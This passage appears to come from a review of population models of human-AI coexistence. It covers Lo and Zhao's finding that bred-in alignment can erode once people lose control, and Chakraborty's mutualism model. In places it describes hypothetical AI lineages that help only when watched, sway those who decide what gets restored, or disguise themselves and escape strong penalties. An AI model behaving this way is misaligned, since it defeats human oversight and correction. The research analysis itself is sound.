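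Alignment that people have bred into AI may not last after people lose control. If alignment slows a lineage's growth by 5% per AI generation and people restore all systems alike, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 AI generations. The decline is slower if people target restoration more accurately. In three simulations, the average aligned share was still at least 0.87 one human generation after control ended, although it was falling toward 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. A society that checked its AI systems a few decades after losing control might therefore see little sign of the eventual result.

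### How much depends on the assumptions

The prediction that people could die out depends on how much harm is assumed. If β<sub>−</sub> in the earlier example were 0.15 instead of 0.5, the human population would keep growing even if no AI system helped, because its natural growth rate of 0.2 would outweigh the harm. Self-directed machines in orbit might do very little damage, while ones that bought up farmland might do a great deal. The helpful and harmful effects are fixed inputs to the equations, with no account of what causes them. Aligned activity in the model always helps people, although a real service could help them at first, then make them dependent and harm them later.

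Human growth also has no ceiling in Lo and Zhao's model, unlike in the competition equations used to examine Moravec's argument. People and AI do not share a supply of land or energy, and when they coexist, both populations grow forever. The model can show people disappearing because AI harms them, but it can't test whether AI would displace them by using the same resources better.

The model also assumes that instances of a lineage act independently. A lineage can insure itself only if some of its instances help people while others don't, but instances that share weights may behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage take the same action in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none, unless the two do equally well. With shocks in 2% of generations, a cost of 10% and perfect targeting, selection favours full alignment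 only if the self-restoration ratio is below about 0.006, compared with a limit of 0.204 when instances act independently. Copies of a digital mind that face different situations will probably fall between these two cases.

The AI systems in the model do not plan. A more capable system might predict which behaviour people would reward, help only when they were watching, or try to influence the people who decide what to restore. Planning could also benefit people. A lineage that understood how its own growth would weaken human support might decide to grow more slowly, though selection would then favour rivals that didn't.

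Selection also takes time, and even 12 human generations take about 300 years. Developers can change an AI's behaviour in one training run, and lineages can copy useful behaviour from each other, but in the population model a lineage only passes on its aligned share. The results are therefore more relevant to separate lineages that reproduce for centuries without much redesign than to today's AI products.

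Nobody has good estimates of the parameters. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. The favoured share exceeded what people needed in only 2.4% of combinations. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal yield raised this to 36.4%. With no rewards but more favourable ranges for shocks, accuracy, cost and the required share, it was 99.7%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and don't estimate the chance of human survival, but they suggest that rewarding helpful systems in normal times could matter a great deal.

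### Another model of mutualism

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) starts with a relationship that benefits both humans and AI and asks what keeps it stable. His equations describe people and AI on three connected levels: physical, psychological and social. In the model, each side supplies things the other needs, conflict carries a penalty, and governance limits what either side can do.

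Chakraborty derives conditions under which the system settles into the same balance between people and AI wherever it starts. In Lo and Zhao's model, a few early shocks can determine whether people flourish or disappear. This difference matters for policy because a society can recover from its mistakes if coexistence has one stable balance, but if there is a point of no return, it has to act before reaching it.

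In both models, moderate control works best. In Chakraborty's simulations, too little or too much governance could lead to domination, a relationship stuck at a low level of benefit, or AI that could not develop. Lo and Zhao find that strong penalties can also be harmful because they reward disguise and escape.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Chakraborty includes governance in the equations as a stabilizing force. Lo and Zhao instead ask whether people would keep putting resources into the checks that mutualism depends on, and whether AI lineages that stopped contributing would outgrow the rest.
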